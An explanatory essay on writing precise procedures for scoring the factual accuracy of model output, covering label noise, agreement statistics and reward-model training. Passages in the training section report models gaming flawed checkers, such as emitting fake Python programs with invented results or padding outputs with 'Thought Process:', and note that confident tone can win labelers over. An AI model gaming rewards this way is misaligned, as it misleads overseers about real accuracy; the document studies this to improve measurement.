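# Designing a precise procedure for scoring the factual accuracy of text

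## The problem of scoring factual accuracy by a fixed procedure

Language models, the AI systems that generate text in reply to a prompt, produce both true and false statements. To measure how often they produce false ones, or to train them to do so less, people need to read the output and record how accurate it is. One researcher can score a small sample using their own judgment, but training requires far more records. These come from labelers, who read and score text under written instructions. If the instructions are loose, two careful labelers can give the same answer different scores.

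Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the writing of such instructions a research problem of its own. In 2022 he posted a request for research on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical work on AI safety. His problem takes three things as given: a real-world setting in which text appears, a collection of contexts in that setting, and a distribution of texts for each context. A context is whatever the text responds to, such as a question or a document. Hilton's own examples line up like this:

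| Setting | Contexts | Texts for each context |
|---|---|---|
| Google search snippets | the search queries made in 2021 | the snippets Google currently shows |
| Outputs of OpenAI's models | the questions in ELI5, a dataset of requests for simple explanations | answers from a language model |
| Abstracts on the preprint server arXiv | all the papers on the server | the abstract a certain person would write after reading the paper |

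The task is to write a procedure that takes a context *c* and a text *t* from the matching distribution and returns a number *s*(*c*, *t*) for factual accuracy. A person or a machine may have written the text, and Hilton thinks people can study the problem largely without machine learning, at least at first. The distribution matters because a procedure only has to work on text that appears in its setting. A procedure that works on two-line search snippets may fail on abstracts. It may also fail on snippets once people start writing them to score well, because the snippets are no longer the kind it was designed for.

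### An example passage

Suppose a user asks, "How tall is the Eiffel Tower, and who designed it?", and a model answers:

> It is about 330 metres tall. It was built for the 1889 World's Fair. Gustave Eiffel designed it alone. Parisians loved it from the start.

The question is the context, and the answer contains four claims, a claim being one statement that a labeler can judge by itself.

The stated height of "about 330" metres is right. The Eiffel Tower reached 330 metres on 15 March 2022, when it gained a new radio antenna (Reuters, *Eiffel Tower grows 6 metres after new antenna attached*, 2022). A labeler with a reference book from 2021 would find 324 metres, and would have to decide whether that counts as "about 330". A claim can therefore be true without being "supported", meaning backed by the source named in the procedure. Reiter (2020), in *Evaluating accuracy*, makes much the same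 distinction between factual accuracy and data accuracy, and argues that researchers must define accuracy before asking anyone to annotate it.

The World's Fair claim is also true. *The birth of the Eiffel tower*, by the tower's operator on Google Arts & Culture, describes the competition France held for a 300-metre tower at the 1889 exhibition.

The claim that Eiffel designed the tower alone is false. The tower's operator dates the idea to June 1884 and credits it to Émile Nouguier and Maurice Koechlin, the two chief engineers in Eiffel's company. In *Who Built the Eiffel Tower?*, an article based on an interview with the historian Bertrand Lemoine, Zeitoun (2016) adds that Eiffel showed little interest at first but was won over by the architect Stephen Sauvestre's embellishments. The patent carried the names of Eiffel, Nouguier and Koechlin, and Eiffel later bought out the two engineers.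 A labeler in a hurry could still reach the wrong verdict from these sources, because the Reuters report describes the tower as "built by Gustave Eiffel" and Zeitoun, some way before the passage on Nouguier and Koechlin, attributes Eiffel's fame partly to the tower's design.

The last claim is the troublesome one. On 14 February 1887, while workers were building the foundations, the newspaper *Le Temps* published a protest by artists against the "useless and monstrous" tower. History Today's *The Controversial Construction of Eiffel’s Tower* counts forty-seven signatories, including the composer Charles Gounod, the writer Guy de Maupassant and Charles Garnier, the architect of the Paris Opera. According to the same article, public opinion warmed as the tower rose, and a wave of "Eiffelomania" in 1889 led Gounod and the painter Ernest Meissonier to withdraw their opposition. On another Google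 Arts & Culture page, the operator calls the tower an immediate success and reports that almost 30,000 people climbed the stairs in the first week, before the lifts worked, and that 1,953,122 visited during the exhibition.

Labelers can know all of this and still disagree. The protest counts against the claim if "the start" means 1887, but the crowds count in its favour if it means the opening in 1889. "Parisians" could mean all of them, most of them or a good many. Neither forty-seven artists nor two million visitors from all over the world are a good sample of the city. A labeler who accepts the claim reports three true claims out of four, and one who rejects it reports two, though neither has misread an instruction. Hilton observes that vague, subjective or holistic claims like this arise even on factual topics.

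### What the procedure has to do

Hilton asks for three properties, one of which is that people can carry out the procedure. A labeler can open a linked page and look for the height of the tower in about a minute. Searching company archives to work out who drew which girder would give better answers about the design, but almost nobody would finish. Hilton points out that a procedure for labelers can still include long and boring steps, whereas Wikipedia depends on rules that scattered volunteers will agree to follow.

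The procedure should also be as unambiguous as possible, so that different people reach the same score except for a minimal number of "irreducible" judgment calls. The question "Does the linked page give a height between 329 and 331 metres?" meets this standard. The labeling instructions for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer questions, did not. Dunn (2024) worked through them in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, the report of a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago that began as a response to Hilton's request. He found them by far the most thorough of any he had seen, but still ran into many ambiguous cases and misleading verdicts. For instance, the instructions let labelers accept a claim as common knowledge, which varies wildly from person to person. Many people would call it common knowledge that Eiffel designed the Eiffel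 Tower. Dunn dropped the category from his own procedures. Some judgment calls would remain however the instructions were written, such as how many unhappy artists it takes to refute a sentence about Parisians.

Finally, selecting text with a high score has to do good, to the extent that accuracy matters in the setting. A model might write twenty answers about the tower, with the user seeing only the one that scores highest. That answer will probably leave out the sentence about Eiffel working alone if labelers check each claim against an independent history, but may well keep it if they rate how authoritative the answer sounds. Hilton includes the effect of people knowing the procedure, since readers who understand and endorse it will trust the text more, and he takes Wikipedia as evidence that clear rules can earn such trust. Readers who learned that a high score meant an authoritative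 tone would have good reason to ignore the score. He admits that this requirement is fuzzy. Outcomes depend on criteria other than accuracy and on how hard anyone optimizes, and any procedure eventually loses its value as a measure once people aim at it (Goodhart's law).

In training, selection usually relies on a second model, called a reward model. Labelers score a sample of outputs, or pick the better of two, and engineers train the reward model to predict those labels from the context and the text. For paired comparisons, a common choice is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that labelers prefer answer *A* to answer *B* as 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))), where *r* is the reward model's output for each answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring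 answers more probable. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, Evans lists this method among the promising routes to truthful models, with truthfulness as one of the labelers' criteria. The reward model usually stays fixed while the language model changes, an arrangement Hilton thinks researchers can improve on. Labelers don't read most of the new answers. Any feature of a text that predicts a high label, including a confident tone, can raise the reward, and training then produces more of it.

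### Why the properties conflict

Counting citations is a simple, unambiguous procedure, and two labelers will almost always agree on the result. But the count is a poor target, because a model can raise it by adding links without making any claim more accurate.

Readers also can't be relied on to notice irrelevant citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who compared two answers from models with web search, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see which features went with winning. Answers with more citations were more likely to win. For a subset of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so in both cases each normalised unit of difference went with about a third higher odds of winning. The analysis is correlational,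 so the citations may not have caused the wins, but it gives no sign that voters penalised irrelevant ones.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found different preferences in 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by researchers with access to the cited sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in citation count was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning, and a more varied set of sources with a 1.8-point higher chance. Results varied across four judge models, which are language models that stand in for labelers. One marked down heavily cited answers by 12.8 points, and two showed no significant effect. Both studies measure preference rather than accuracy, but many reward models learn from preferences, and these preferences show no consistent link between the number of citations and the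 quality of the answer.

At the other extreme, a procedure could tell labelers to ask whether an expert would endorse the text. This is a good target, because readers want an answer that a historian of the tower would endorse. But labelers would have to guess what the historian would say, and their guesses would differ. Some would guess that the historian would accept "Parisians loved it" as a harmless simplification, while others would guess that the historian would reject it. Hiring real historians would remove the guesswork, but few projects could afford it, and historians also disagree with each other.

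The obvious remedy is to spell out what an expert would check, and Dunn tried this by writing a series of explicit rules. He started with one reputable source per claim, then tightened the test of reputability, then demanded several sources. The strictest rule required several reputable sources plus another that the evaluator had to find. He then looked for false claims that would pass. "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" passed even the strictest rule, with support from sources including an encyclopedia entry, a news article and books by academics. Dunn counted a source as support whenever a reasonable person might read it that way, because a labeler might do the same. Since he built his examples to break the rules, they show that such failures exist but not how common they are. He still recommends multiple citations plus an independent check for near-term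 models.

### Reliability, error and honesty

In measurement theory, this is a conflict between reliability and validity. A procedure is reliable if repeated use, by the same person or by others, gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Counting citations is reliable but not valid, while imagining an expert aims at the right thing but is unreliable. The usual check on reliability is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two labelers, or a labeler and a researcher, give the same label. Miroyan and colleagues made a comparable check on users' votes for the answer they preferred. In a small sample, excluding ties, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some disagreement was to be expected because the votes recorded preferences.

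Label noise, unlike validity, depends on how people apply the procedure. It is the difference between the recorded label and the label that a correct application would have given. The recorded score for a text *t* is *s*(*t*) + *b*(*t*) + *ε*, where *s*(*t*) is the correct score. The term *ε* is random error unrelated to the text, such as a misclick. If labelers work independently, its typical size in an average of *n* labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so averaging a hundred labels cuts it to a tenth. The term *b*(*t*) is systematic error, which depends on some feature of the text. If labelers tend to pass "Gustave Eiffel designed it alone" because of its confident wording, averaging a hundred labels won't remove the error, and the labelers will still agree with each other. Both kinds of noise make it harder to train models and monitor labelers, which is Hilton's main reason for wanting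 an unambiguous procedure.

A procedure like Hilton's, which takes in a context and a text, can score truthfulness at most, not honesty, because it has no access to beliefs. Evans calls a system truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest but untruthful if it says so, and truthful but dishonest if it says the Earth is round to do well on a science quiz. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty by comparing a model's statement under pressure with the belief it gives when asked separately, and tests accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. In its tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

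### Why Hilton wanted the research, and his doubt

The request grew out of Hilton's work on truthful language models. In a companion post, *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, he notes that existing suggestions for judging model behaviour "are not yet precise enough to be turned into training objectives". He saw two earlier projects as opposite extremes. One proposed the theoretical idea of a negligent falsehood, a statement unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this, but gave only a rough procedure for finding one. The other, WebGPT, had instructions detailed enough to use but gave little justification for them.

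He expected direct benefits, since developers could immediately train on better procedures. He also expected more advanced systems to bring harder versions of the problem, in which people would need AI assistance to evaluate anything, and he wanted the simple version solved first as a starting point and a baseline. He thought the work had fallen to the wrong people, because machine-learning researchers who want accurate models have to pick some procedure and may know little about how other fields establish facts. The question is narrower, closer to engineering practice and less exposed to politics than the question of what humans value in general.

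Dunn came to doubt the value of the work for very powerful systems, and concluded that such research mostly helps with the accuracy of near-term ones. Hilton called the research a gamble because the details of evaluation might not matter very much. A wide range of procedures might be good enough to avoid the very worst outcomes, and the important bottlenecks might be elsewhere. He thought people could judge this better after trying. Dunn's precognition example does not settle whether the details matter, since he had to go looking for it, and a rule that fails on parapsychology may still work well for a claim about the height of a tower.

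## What label noise costs in training

Whether the details of a procedure matter depends partly on how much harm wrong labels do. A short calculation shows that training still works when the errors are random, but it needs more labels. Adding labels does not correct systematic errors.

### The price of random error

The simplest label is a verdict of true or false on one claim. If each verdict is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of the claim's topic or wording, labelers accept a true claim with probability 1 − *e* and a false one with probability *e*. These rates differ by 1 − 2*e*, compared with 1 for perfect labelers, and every difference measured with the labels shrinks by the same factor. If 80% of one model's claims are true and 60% of another's, labelers with *e* = 16% will accept about 70% and 57% of them, so the measured gap is 13.6 points instead of 20.

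Labeling mistakes shrink the observed gap but not the scatter. When labelers accept about half of all claims, the average of *n* verdicts has a typical error of 1/(2√*n*), with or without mistakes. Dividing the observed gap by 1 − 2*e* to recover the true gap also divides the scatter by 1 − 2*e*, which makes it larger. Matching the precision of perfect labels therefore takes 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels.

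Nobody can measure *e* directly without knowing the correct labels, but two labelers can score the same claims. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − *e*)², and when both are wrong, which has probability *e*². The agreement rate is therefore

*A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*),

and rearranging gives (1 − 2*e*)² = 2*A* − 1. So the number of labels grows by a factor of 1/(2*A* − 1).

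Take *A* = 73%, the rate at which WebGPT's labelers agreed when they compared cited answers. Then 2*A* − 1 is 0.46, its square root is about 0.68, and *e* is about 16%. Training needs about 2.2 times as many labels as it would with perfect labelers. Other error rates give:

| Error rate *e* | Agreement rate *A* | Signal left, 1 − 2*e* | Labels needed, relative to perfect labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
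| 5% | 90.5% | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 82% | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 16% | 73% | 0.68 | 2.2 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.60 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 0.40 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 52% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 45% | 50.5% | 0.10 | 100 times |

As labels get noisier, the cost of labeling rises slowly at first and then very fast. A small increase in the agreement rate, from 52% to 58%, cuts the labeling bill by three quarters.

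As long as new claims cost little, it is better to label more claims once each than to ask several labelers about the same claim. At *e* = 16%, a majority of three labelers is wrong about 7% of the time, so their combined verdict is worth about 0.74 of a perfect label. Three single verdicts on different claims are worth 3 × 0.46, or about 1.4 perfect labels.

### What the agreement rate leaves out

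This calculation assumes that labelers err independently of each other, at the same rate on every claim and in both directions. It also assumes that about half the claims pass and that every claim has a correct label. The claim about Parisians is too vague as written to have one, so *e* is undefined for it.

Label noise increases the number of labels needed even more when most claims are true. If 90% of a model's claims are true, perfect labels would vary little, and random mistakes add a lot of variation. At an error rate of 16%, the multiplier on the number of labels needed rises from 2.2 to about 4.3.

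When claims vary in difficulty, the agreement rate also doesn't determine the error rate. Almost every labeler will get the date of the World's Fair right, while the sentence about Parisians may be a coin toss. Suppose 54% of claims are coin tosses and labelers never err on the rest. Two labelers then agree 73% of the time, and their average error rate is 27%. With the same agreement rate and equally hard claims, it would be 16%. A researcher who knows which claims are coin tosses can throw them out and needs 2.2 times as many labels as she would if labelers made no errors. Otherwise, she needs about 4.7 times as many.

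The most serious failure is shared error, which raises the agreement rate instead of lowering it. Judge models share errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, cites a finding that nine leading judge models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Unequal errors and how to correct for them

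Labelers can also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. A labeler who passes anything that sounds plausible will accept many false claims and reject few true ones. Let *a* be the rate of false acceptance and *r* the rate of false rejection. The gap between true and false claims is now *J* = 1 − *a* − *r*, which statisticians call Youden's index. It equals 1 − 2*e* when *a* and *r* both equal *e*.

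With *a* = 30% and *r* = 2%, *J* is 0.68, the same signal as before. But if 90% of the claims are true, two such labelers agree 92% of the time. From that agreement rate, the earlier formula would overestimate the remaining signal as 0.92. The labelers look reliable because most claims are true, but their mistakes fall mostly on the few false claims that training is supposed to remove.

If both rates are known, a simple correction puts the averages right. Replace each recorded label, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, by

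(recorded label − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*).

In the example, an accepted claim now counts as 1.03 and a rejected one as −0.44. True claims average (0.98 × 1.03) − (0.02 × 0.44), which is 1, and false ones average 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, by Wang and colleagues, developed this idea for control tasks before it was used on language models. It used a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, to derive a substitute reward that is right on average. The correction does not reduce scatter. The two possible scores are now 1.47 apart instead of 1, and the gap grows as *a* + *r* approaches 1.

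*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correction to language models trained on rewards from an automatic checker, for example one that compares a model's answer to a maths problem with an answer key. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question, then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This normalization cancels the correction, because the formula above only shifts and rescales the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore skipped the normalization and used the corrected rewards directly in the update.

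They also derived a version that doesn't require the rate of false acceptance, which is often hard to estimate. It gives each accepted answer a weight of *r* and each rejected one a weight of *r* − 1. If *r* is 20%, those weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The checker then accepts 80% of correct answers, so their average weight is (0.8 × 0.2) − (0.2 × 0.8) = 0. Wrong answers have an average weight of −*J*, so training pushes the model away from them and, on average, neither rewards nor penalizes correct answers.

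In one test the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. A small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from Alibaba, averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered this to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The corrections were derived by assuming that error rates do not vary with the text, so it is encouraging that they helped in a test where the rates did vary.

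The gains were smaller with a real checker. The researchers had a small language model recheck a sample of the checker's rejections to estimate *r*. A larger Qwen model reached 43.1% with the correction and 41.1% without it. Training on a judge model's verdicts alone gave 29.6%.

### When the error follows the wording

Suppose labelers accept 90% of true claims in any tone, but accept 40% of false claims when the wording is confident and only 10% when it is hedged. If half of a model's claims are true, its average score is 50% with hedged wording and 65% with confident wording. To gain the same 15 points while still hedging, the model would have to raise its share of true claims from 50% to almost 69%, which is much harder than changing its tone.

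If labelers favour a confident tone, more labels make the problem worse. A reward model trained on a hundred labels can estimate the bonus for confidence only roughly, but with a hundred thousand it can estimate the bonus precisely, and training can exploit it. The same would happen if labelers gave credit for citations without opening them.

Researchers can study label noise more cleanly in arithmetic than in prose, because a program can always find the right answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted different errors in the checker and tracked both the reward it gave and the reward a perfect checker would have given. Some errors were random flips. Others depended on the output, such as rejecting correct answers in a certain format, accepting answers that were merely close,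 or accepting anything that contained a chosen word.

Randomly flipping a moderate share of labels delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers in one format had a similar effect, since the models learned to avoid that format. False acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the models had little left to learn from, and their accuracy levelled off below the level reached with clean labels.

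The choice of password made a large difference. With "Certainly", a model put the word at the start of its answer and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. With "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something like a Python program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

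The error rate at the start of training did not predict any of this. Total collapse could follow even when the checker made very few false acceptances at first, because the model went on to produce the texts that triggered them. The outcome depended on how often the model already used the word and how much reward the word brought. The model did not exploit a version of the error that occurred only half the time.

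The same thing happens with errors that nobody introduced on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a judge model that tended to accept phrases used to introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

These experiments use sums and automatic judges, so they don't show how strongly human labellers favour confident prose. They do suggest that a procedure should accept some extra random error to reduce that bias. Suppose a rule requiring labellers to ignore tone and check a source makes the work harder and lowers agreement from 82% to 73%. If the extra errors are random, the project needs about 40% more labels. Omitting the rule saves the money for those labels but trains the model to sound confident.

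### How much random error training tolerates

There is good evidence that training can still work despite a lot of random error in the labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested this on summaries and dialogue in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They had a language model write pairs of answers and a larger model score them. They treated those scores as the truth, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the resulting preferences, and trained on the pairs. Then they measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

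When less than 30% of the preferences were wrong, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% the trained model still won more than half the time, but at 50% it did worse than the original. The table above shows the same pattern, with most of the harm in the last few rows.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: random label flips, flips that were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and random errors in each answer's score. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate. None consistently favored answers with a particular feature, such as a certain tone, so the finding doesn't extend to systematic error.

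Discarding the least certain pairs helped with the second and third kinds of noise, even when it removed more than half the data. It didn't help with random flips, which are just as common among easy pairs as among close ones. The filter also had an unrealistic advantage, because it measured certainty with the same scores that served as the ground truth.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out why learning survives when an automatic checker supplies the rewards. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong. In their simplified account of GRPO, it changes over time as

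d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only affects how long that takes. If *J* is zero, nothing systematic happens. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. Experiments on Python programming problems showed the same switch at *J* = 0.

Under the formula, training also changes nothing if every answer is wrong at the start (*p* = 1), because there are no correct answers to reinforce. A model that always credits the tower to Eiffel alone would learn nothing about Nouguier and Koechlin this way, even from perfect labels.

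In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a *J* of only 0.2. A Qwen model still rose from under 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 76% for clean rewards. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. In another study, researchers flipped the rewards of individual answers, and flipping just 10% lowered scores by 3 to 5 points. In a third, which used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model.

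That last study is probably closest to a project that pays people to check facts. When a program marks the answers, needing 25 times as many labels may only mean a longer run. People who read sources are slow and expensive, so a project with a fixed budget can't collect enough extra labels to make up for the noise, and the trained model ends up worse.

### Gains that the labels did not cause

Other results look better than the labels can explain. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, which had no connection to whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. *J* is zero for random rewards, so they can't have taught the model which answers were right. Llama and OLMo2 models, which come from other developers, improved little or got worse.

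Researchers still disagree about why training on bad rewards can raise Qwen's benchmark scores. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training leads Qwen to retrieve answers it had memorised. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same model on arithmetic problems it could not have seen. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random and incorrect ones brought small, unstable gains at best. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests more broadly that some random updates happen to reinforce useful behaviour the model could already produce. On any of these accounts, a rising benchmark score is weak evidence that the labels were any good.

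Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers that Shao and colleagues had used for training and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases the checker had marked a correct answer wrong because its format differed from the key's. A fuller check, using GPT-5 models and manual review, removed 16.4% of the data.

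Training on the remaining answers, all of them wrong, led to a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box. Mixing wrong answers into clean data lowered the score by about 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the total, and the drop grew steadily as their share increased.

The model itself had produced these wrong answers, and Zhu and Kang think that is why they did so much harm. During training, its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data, because the answer key marked its own frequent mistakes as correct. Cai and colleagues' correction for false rejections did not help, even with the true error rates, because it assumes that mistakes are unrelated to the question. Labelers who share a common misconception with the model could cause the same problem.

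*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong one and reached a more optimistic conclusion than Zhu and Kang. In most settings, results stayed close to those from clean labels with up to 30% of the labels wrong. Qwen's results held up with as many as 70% wrong on maths and science, but both Qwen and Llama got worse at 50% on problems about graphs. The two papers differ partly over what counts as close, since a loss of a point or two at low noise fits both descriptions. Llama's training reward on maths looked nearly the same however many labels were wrong, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

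Labeling mistakes made by people also harm training. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They corrected these and trained five models on each version. The models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. Writing a database query is different from judging a claim, but the annotators made these errors because ordinary language is ambiguous, which also makes claims hard to judge.

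### Fewer labels or better ones

If wrong labels do enough harm in training, a smaller and cleaner training set might beat a larger one. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) tested this in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, using a model that scores whether a document supports a text. An earlier scorer, AlignScore, was trained on 4.7 million examples adapted from other tasks. Many of its negative examples came from a language model that generated answers meant to be wrong, but some of those answers were right.

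Wang and colleagues removed fake answers that were too similar to the real one, dropped four datasets that did not help, and left out documents too long for the model to read in full. This cut the training set to 452,000 examples, about a tenth of its original size. With the same underlying model, RoBERTa, the chance that the scorer ranks a supported text above an unsupported one rose from 83.2% to 84.1%.

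The final system reached 86.4%, but most of the extra gain came with a different underlying model, prior training on a related task and synthetic examples with altered names and numbers. Cleaning alone made a small difference, but it allowed a system trained on a tenth of the data to score slightly higher than one trained on all of it.

In *WeCheck*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) kept noisy labels and estimated how far to trust them. Three existing scorers labelled each text as supported or unsupported by its source, or gave no label when their scores were inconclusive. A statistical model estimated each scorer's accuracy from the pattern of agreements and disagreements, without any correct labels. It then gave each text a probability of being supported, such as 0.8, instead of a yes or no. The researchers discarded the least certain cases and trained a new scorer on the rest. The new scorer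 averaged 84.8% on a standard set of tests, 3.3 points above the best previous method, with about a twenty-fifth of the parameters.

The method treats the scorers' votes as independent, as the calculation at the start did with the labelers. If two scorers both tend to overrate the accuracy of fluent text, the method will count their shared mistake as confirmation.

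## What label noise hides in monitoring

People who pay for labels need to check whether the labelers are doing the work, and people who release a model need to check how often it makes false statements. Both checks compare one set of verdicts with another. Label noise adds disagreements that are not caused by careless labelers or false statements, and these can easily outnumber the disagreements the checks are meant to find.

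### Checking the labelers

Researchers can check a labeler by doing some of the same tasks themselves and comparing verdicts, or by slipping in items whose answers they already know. Those answers must be beyond dispute, so known-answer items tend to be clearer than ordinary ones.

The agreement rate on shared tasks is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because two people who accept most claims will often agree by luck. Take two of the lenient labelers from the previous section, who accept 98% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If 90% of claims are true, their verdicts on 1,000 claims would typically look like this:

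| | Second labeler accepts | Second labeler rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler accepts | 873 | 39 |
| First labeler rejects | 39 | 49 |

They agree on 922 claims, the 92% calculated earlier. But each of them accepts about 91% of claims, and two people who accepted that many at random, without reading anything, would agree about 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

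κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is the agreement rate and *C* is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is about 0.52, which is much less impressive than 92%. When both labelers accept half of all claims, *C* is 0.5 and kappa equals 2*A* − 1, the quantity that set the cost of training in the previous section.

Kappa also depends on the share of claims that are true. Two labelers who each mislabel 16% of true claims and 16% of false ones agree 73% of the time, whatever that share is. Their kappa is 0.46 if half the claims are true, but only 0.24 if 90% are. So kappa may fall because a project's model has improved, even if its labelers haven't changed. Reporting the agreement rate and the share of accepted claims alongside kappa makes this easier to spot.

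### Guessing and honest disagreement

Suppose a labeler guesses on one task in five and works carefully on the rest. Under an ambiguous procedure, careful labelers might agree with the researchers on 74% of yes-or-no tasks, close to the 73% agreement among WebGPT's labelers. A guess agrees with the researchers half the time, so the guesser's agreement rate is 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 69%. In 100 shared tasks, the guesser would disagree about 31 times and a careful labeler about 26 times, but chance typically moves either count by 4 or 5.

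If a clearer procedure raises the careful labelers' agreement rate to 95%, the guesser agrees 86% of the time. Over 100 tasks, the guesser would have about 14 disagreements, compared with about 5 for a careful labeler, whose count typically varies by only about 2 through chance.

To see how many shared tasks the researchers need, let *p*₀ be the careful labelers' agreement rate and *p*₁ the guesser's. A standard two-sided test at 5% significance, with an 80% chance of detecting the guesser, requires about

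*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

shared tasks.

| | Ambiguous procedure | Clear procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labeler's agreement with researchers | 74% | 95% |
| Guesser's agreement with researchers | 69.2% | 86% |
| Shared tasks needed | about 680 | about 64 |
| Labeling time at ten minutes a task | about 113 hours | about 11 hours |

If one task in ten is shared, a full-time labeler would finish the 64 shared tasks in under three weeks. Finishing 680 would take more than six months, and the guesses would go into the training data throughout. The researchers have to do the shared tasks too, although they can reuse their verdicts to check other labelers.

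Even after 680 tasks, a low agreement rate does not prove carelessness. A labeler might read every source but take "from the start" to mean 1887, and so reject the claim that Parisians loved the tower. Suppose one task in ten depends on an interpretation like this, and other careful labelers side with the researchers on half of those tasks, while she never does. Her agreement rate is then 5 points below theirs, almost the same as the guesser's. If the researchers dismiss her, they lose a careful labeler, and the others learn to guess what the researchers think.

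Easy items help distinguish the guesser from the dissenter, because the guesser will get about one in ten wrong while the dissenter will get nearly all of them right. A question about the year of the World's Fair works well, but it tests only whether the labeler is paying attention, and a labeler can pass every such question and still judge vague claims badly.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

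In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each labeler's error rates from the labels alone, without knowing the correct verdicts. The calculation usually starts with the majority verdict on each claim and uses these verdicts to estimate how often each labeler accepts true claims and false ones. It then computes the probability that each claim is true, giving more weight to labelers with lower error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

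The weights depend on the kind of mistake a labeler makes. When one of the lenient labelers accepts a claim, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 0.98/0.30, or about 3. When the same labeler rejects a claim, the odds fall by a factor of 0.70/0.02, or 35, because lenient labelers rarely reject true claims. A verdict from a labeler who always guesses doesn't change the odds.

A simplified case with three labelers shows how this is possible without an answer key. Assume that half the claims are true and that each labeler errs equally often in both directions. If the first two labelers err on 5% of claims and the third on 14%, the first two agree with each other 90.5% of the time, and each agrees with the third 82.4% of the time. The third labeler's error rate *e*₃ then follows from the three agreement rates:

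(1 − 2*e*₃)² = (2*A*₁₃ − 1)(2*A*₂₃ − 1) / (2*A*₁₂ − 1) = 0.648² / 0.81 ≈ 0.52,

which gives *e*₃ = 14%. With only two labelers, nobody could tell whose mistakes had lowered the agreement rate. WeCheck, described in the previous section, used the same idea to estimate the accuracy of its three automatic scorers.

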